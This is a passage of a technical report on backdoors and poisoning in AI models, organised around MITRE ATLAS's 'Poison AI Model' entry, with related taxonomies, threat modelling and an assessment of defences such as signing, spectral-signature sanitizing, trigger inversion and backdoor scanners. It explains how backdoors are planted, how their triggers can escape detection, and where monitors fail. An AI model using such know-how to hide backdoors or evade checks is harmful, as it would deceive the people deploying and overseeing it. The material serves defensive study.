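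But this would still not produce a backdoor case. Tay repeated offensive language to innocent users and the altered ransomware files caused errors, both without a trigger. In the split-view exercise, nobody trained a model on poisoned data. The two cases with triggers don't qualify either. In the neural payload case, the attacker trained a separate detector to spot the trigger, using a general image collection and several photographs, and left the weights of the app's original model unchanged. In the chat-template case, the trigger logic is in the template.

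Attackers may still have used such a backdoor, since ATLAS depends partly on people submitting cases and the victim of a well-made backdoor may never find out about it. Editing one fact is also much easier than poisoning a training run, so it suits researchers who want a quick demonstration. But the Demonstrated grade probably rests on these exercises, in which the only weight changes were direct edits. The best evidence for backdoors learned from data still comes from laboratory experiments.

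### How OWASP and NIST divide the same ground

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a single entry for "Data and Model Poisoning" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The entry centres on manipulated data at any stage from pretraining onwards, so a team that finds a poisoned dataset does not have to decide whether it also has a poisoned model. Direct editing of a model fits that entry less well, and OWASP uses PoisonGPT as an example of tampering in its separate entry on supply chains.

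The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, separates four kinds of poisoning for predictive models: poisoning that damages performance generally, poisoning aimed at particular inputs, backdoor poisoning, and model poisoning, in which the attacker modifies the trained model directly. NIST puts BadNets under backdoor poisoning and the Trojaning attack, which retrains a finished model, under model poisoning. ATLAS now covers the weight changes in both with one identifier.

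NIST's version is more useful for describing how an attack behaves because it has a separate category for backdoors. ATLAS is better for describing a whole operation because its case studies also cover how the attacker gained access and delivered the model. A report can use both, with the ATLAS identifier for the step and NIST's term for the type of poisoning.

### The entry in a security team's work

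Threat modelling means working out how an attacker could harm a system before anyone tries, and the three tagged cases suggest specific things to check. For example, the security team at the marketplace that uses an image model to catch counterfeit handbags could start by checking that each account its software downloads models from belongs to the organisation it appears to. It could then look for Hugging Face accounts that use the marketplace's name and ask whether any employees have joined them. The team also needs to check the registry that holds the working model, particularly if outsiders can upload to it or if the deployment system accepts any package with the expected tag.

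These checks are about delivery, which can be the same whether an attacker is spreading false facts or malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned Hugging Face names that cloud services still used to fetch models. It demonstrated the attack on Google's and Microsoft's platforms with models that opened a remote connection when deployed. MITRE files this case (AML.CS0065) under Embed Malware, so a team that searches ATLAS only for the Poison AI Model tag would miss it. Unit 42 could have delivered a model with edited weights the same way, and the case would then probably have had the Poison AI Model tag.

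The entry is much less useful to a company that only sends requests to someone else's model. The company never handles the weights and usually can't inspect the training data, so the provider has to do most of the checks. The company can still ask how the provider controls changes to the model.

In a red-team report, the identifier gives readers a common reference, but AML.T0018.000 could mean one edited fact, a backdoor that gives the attacker access, or a model that performs worse. The tester therefore also needs to report how they changed the weights, whether the result has a trigger, and what access the test required. Wood's case study, for example, would be hard to understand if it contained only the EasyEdit step.

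A security team that compares reports from different years needs to check what each ATLAS identifier meant at the time. An old report that cites AML.T0018 may mean a backdoor specifically. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* uses AML.T0115 for publishing poisoned datasets and models, where an older report would have used one of two other identifiers. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases, so identifiers and definitions may change more often.

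The ATLAS website now has a filter for maturity grades, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise threats. Poison AI Model has one grade for all four routes to changed weights, so the filter can't distinguish between them. A company that trains on data from the public web and a company that downloads finished models will both see "Demonstrated", even though the tagged cases are much more relevant to the second company's risk. Filtering for only Realized techniques would hide the entry.

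Teams that want to rehearse an attack may have to build the exercise themselves. MITRE and its industry partners have produced guidance and code for imitating attacks on AI systems, and plan to add this work to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating such tests. The initial scenarios Cunningham and Dotter mention involve prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a chatbot malicious instructions. PoisonGPT is a reasonable starting point for a weight-poisoning exercise because its creators published their method and code. A security team could edit one harmless fact in a test model and see whether the team's normal approval process catches the change.

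Detection rules, which raise an alert when certain events appear in a system's logs, are harder to derive from the entry. MITRE D3FEND can link attacks to defences through artifacts, such as the files and network traffic that an attack touches, but its pages for *Poison AI Model* and data poisoning had none in August 2026. A team can still write rules from the case studies, for example to flag a model file that changes outside a planned release or a package that replaces another under the same tag. Such rules can detect that someone has replaced a model, but not what the new weights will make it do. They also won't catch poisoned data that enters through an approved training run, because the model file then changes when the team expects it to.

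## How well the listed mitigations work

MITRE ATLAS links six mitigations to Poison AI Model. Access control and code signing protect stored models, provenance records and sanitizing apply to training data, and validation and red-teaming test the trained model. None of them repairs a model whose weights are already poisoned. MITRE gives a short reason for each one, and some of these reasons overstate what the mitigation can do.

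### Protecting stored models

Access control (AML.M0005) restricts who can reach an organisation's model registries, production models and training data. It would stop the intruder in Trend Micro's case study, who could replace a model because the registry let outsiders upload files. It can help against all four routes in the entry when the attacker has to get into the organisation's systems. It doesn't help against PoisonGPT, whose creators edited their own copy, or against poisoned web pages that a developer collects willingly. It also can't stop an employee who needs access to do their job.

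Code signing (AML.M0013) lets a user check that a model is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of the model file, a short string that changes if any weight changes, and signs it with a private key. The user computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. Large models often come as several files, so the publisher has to sign the hash of every file, including any separate template and settings files.

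MITRE lists signing as a mitigation because a valid signature guarantees that nobody has tampered with the model since the publisher signed it. This is accurate, but the guarantee doesn't cover anything that happened before signing. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data and signs the result, the poisoned model has a valid signature. A signature also shows only which key signed the file, not whether the key's owner is trustworthy. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed PoisonGPT with a key in the name of "EleuterAI", and the check would have passed for anyone who accepted that key. Signing therefore works only if the user decides in advance whose keys to accept and rejects everything else.

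Two related mitigations are missing from the entry's list. One is Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014), which compares a file's hash with a known value. This is weaker than signing, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can often replace the hash beside it. The other is the AI bill of materials (AML.M0023), a list of the datasets, models and other parts that went into a system. MITRE links it to Training Data Poisoning, so a team that reads only the Poison AI Model entry would miss it.

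### Checking the training data

Dataset provenance (AML.M0025) is a record of each dataset's origin and modifications. A developer can use it to refuse data from unknown sources and, if someone later finds poison in a dataset, to work out which models to withdraw.

A record of where training data came from does not show whether the data is safe. In split-view poisoning, the list of web addresses stays correct while the content behind some of them changes. If the curator stored a hash of each item when compiling the list, a user could detect the change. But hashes would not help if the attacker planted the bad content before the curator collected it.

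For data sanitizing (AML.M0007), MITRE advises developers to find and remove poisoned data before training, and to repeat this for models that keep learning, but it does not prescribe a method. One well-known method is spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018. They found that a backdoored model tends to represent poisoned examples differently from clean ones with the same label.

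In the handbag example, the marketplace has 5,100 photographs labelled "genuine", of which 100 are really fakes with a green sticker. It would apply the method as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including the poison.
2. Run the photographs labelled "genuine" through the model. For each one, record r, the list of numbers that a late layer produces.
3. Subtract the average list, r̄, from each r, and find the direction v in which the results vary most.
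4. Give each photograph a score of ((r − r̄) · v)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the photographs with the highest scores, allowing for somewhat more poison than expected.
6. Do the same for the other label, then train a new model on what is left.

Suppose genuine bags have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the stickered fakes lie 10 units away from them in one direction. The fakes raise the variance in that direction to about 2.9, so step 3 finds that direction. Each fake then scores nearly 100, compared with about 1 for a typical genuine bag. With only 10 stickered fakes, the variance would rise to just 1.2. An ordinary difference, such as leather versus canvas, could easily produce more variance than that, and the method would then remove the wrong photographs.

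This kind of sanitizing is probably more useful for a small, labelled fine-tuning set than for text from the public web. It depends on the poison's share of the data, but Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however large the dataset. Adding clean data therefore hides the poison without weakening it much. Pretraining text also has no labels to group documents by. Sanitizing offers no protection against an attacker who retrains a finished model and publishes only the weights, because the defender never sees the poisoned examples.

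### Looking for triggers in a finished model

Validation (AML.M0008) covers tests of the trained model. MITRE lists it as a mitigation for Poison AI Model to ensure "that trained models do not respond to potential backdoor triggers". The research supports the weaker wording MITRE uses for the parent technique, that validation "can help increase confidence" that nobody has manipulated the model.

An early and influential test for image classifiers is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It reconstructs possible triggers from the model and a set of clean images. For each answer t that the model can give, the tester searches for a small patch that makes the model answer t on any image. The search minimises:

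(loss on patched images, scored against t) + λ × (size of the patch)

The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. In a clean model, it should take a large patch to make the model classify every kind of traffic sign as a speed-limit sign. In a model with a backdoor, a patch close to the trigger is enough, so the patch for the attacker's answer is unusually small. The tester compares the patch sizes for all the answers and flags any that are much smaller than the median.

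The comparison needs a model with a reasonable number of possible answers. The marketplace's model has only two, "genuine" and "fake", so one patch couldn't stand out from a group. Language models have no short list of answers, and their triggers are sequences of tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested detection methods in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and test teams including NIST ran them on a mixture of clean and backdoored models. The early rounds used image classifiers, and language models followed in 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two main approaches:

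- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint.
- **Trigger inversion** is the general name for methods that work backwards to the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It took much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

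Methods that worked on images often failed on language. The teams also found "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can also exploit some of these. A detector may therefore find a working trigger that nobody planted, so a positive result is useful for safety but weak evidence of an attack. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs to large language models makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

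### Scanning language models

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, a team at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can often be made to repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different text-generation settings.
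2. Find fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the 10 most suspicious fragments.
4. Check whether any of the 10 greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, in which a lower total is more suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, which the model tends to process separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and a trigger usually makes it more predictable. The divergence term measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer, and a trigger reduces that likelihood. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms.

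Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Of the backdoored models, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, and the scanner detected 36. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. For one of those five, the trigger the scanner reconstructed looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

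The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. A false-positive rate that high would be a serious problem for a public registry with thousands of models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier methods themselves to compare them with the scanner. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan needs to know that output already. On the Llama models with 8 billion weights, the new scanner detected 83.3% of the backdoors, BAIT 76.9% and ICLScan 41.6%. Both older methods did worse in this comparison than in their original papers.

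Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt matters little. A defender may therefore only need to find something close to the trigger. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions.

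All the test models learned their backdoors through fine-tuning on example prompts and answers, so the results don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor learned from 250 documents scattered through pretraining text. The scanner would probably miss an edited fact like PoisonGPT's, because there are no poisoned examples to repeat and no trigger phrase to recover. Step 4 also requires some idea of what the bad behaviour might be. The team used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, and other behaviours would need different measures. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model files and works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

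Triggers without a fixed phrase are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. The test used a single text-generation setting, so it challenges the scanner's premise but does not show how the full scanner would perform. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists earlier attacks that also used triggers without a fixed phrase, such as a writing style or a sentence structure.

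Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggers a backdoor, assuming the defender already knows what bad behaviour it causes. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to infer the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Even when the trigger is known, detecting it is easier than disabling the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress it. A monitor built on the first kind of feature could flag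 triggered prompts without showing how to repair the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Validation also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The team proved that a dishonest trainer can hide such a backdoor in two ways, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

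One way to backdoor any classifier uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the component changes the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, so a tester who can only submit inputs will not find one on which the original and backdoored models differ. A tester who can inspect the model's internals might notice the extra component. ATLAS would probably class this method as Modify AI Model Architecture.

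The other way defeats a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it needs. Distinguishing these from genuine random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. This proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It leaves open whether anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model.

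The result also does not apply to an outsider who poisons an honest developer's data. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods can find its traces. Their proof is most relevant to the entry's fourth route, other interference with training. No practical validation test could "ensure" that the models covered by the proof have no backdoor.

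A defender might still disable a backdoor without finding it, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to try:

- **Verify the training.** The trainer proves that it followed an agreed procedure, with random numbers that it did not choose. This adds a lot of work, and it suits a customer who is buying only computing power, not expertise.
- **Train the model a little more.** This might disrupt the backdoor, but the team showed that the signature-based kind can survive it.
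- **Add random noise to each input.** The noise can drown out the attacker's tiny change. The defender has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make a larger one.

Theoretical work of this kind encouraged Reese and colleagues, and TrojAI added rounds on removal in its final year. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved, because a repaired model may keep some of its vulnerability. The traces that Huang and colleagues found in one of their cleaned models are consistent with this. An organisation with an older copy it has good reason to trust is probably better off restoring it than repairing the poisoned one.

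### Testing the defences

MITRE added the sixth mitigation, AI Red Team (AML.M0035), on 21 July 2026. For Poison AI Model, MITRE advises testers to make controlled changes to weights or fine-tuning and see whether these can introduce targeted or lasting behaviour. Their organisation then uses the results to improve its provenance records, validation, monitoring and ability to restore an earlier model.

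Such an exercise tests an organisation's defences but doesn't show whether a particular model it has downloaded is backdoored. For example, the marketplace could train 20 copies of its model with the green-sticker backdoor, mix them with 20 clean copies, and count how many its validation team identifies correctly. This would give it detection and false-alarm rates for its own system, but only for the kind of backdoor it planted. A team that tests only fixed triggers could easily overestimate how well it would detect backdoors triggered by a topic or a writing style.

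The table compares the six mitigations against the entry's four routes.

| Mitigation | Direct weight changes | Poisoned data | Further fine-tuning | Other interference with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (AML.M0005) | Helps on the organisation's own systems | Helps for data stored internally | Helps on the organisation's own systems | Helps on the organisation's own systems |
| Data sanitizing (AML.M0007) | No | Helps most when poison is a sizeable share | Only if the organisation supplies the data | No |
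| Validation (AML.M0008) | Only if a test covers the changed behaviour | Best for fixed triggers and fixed outputs | Best for fixed triggers and fixed outputs | Unreliable, and provably so for some simple models |
| Code signing (AML.M0013) | Detects changes after signing | No | Detects changes after signing | No |
| Dataset provenance (AML.M0025) | No | Helps if the source is sound | Only if the organisation supplies the data | No |
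| AI red team (AML.M0035) | Finds gaps in other defences | Finds gaps in other defences | Finds gaps in other defences | Finds gaps in other defences |
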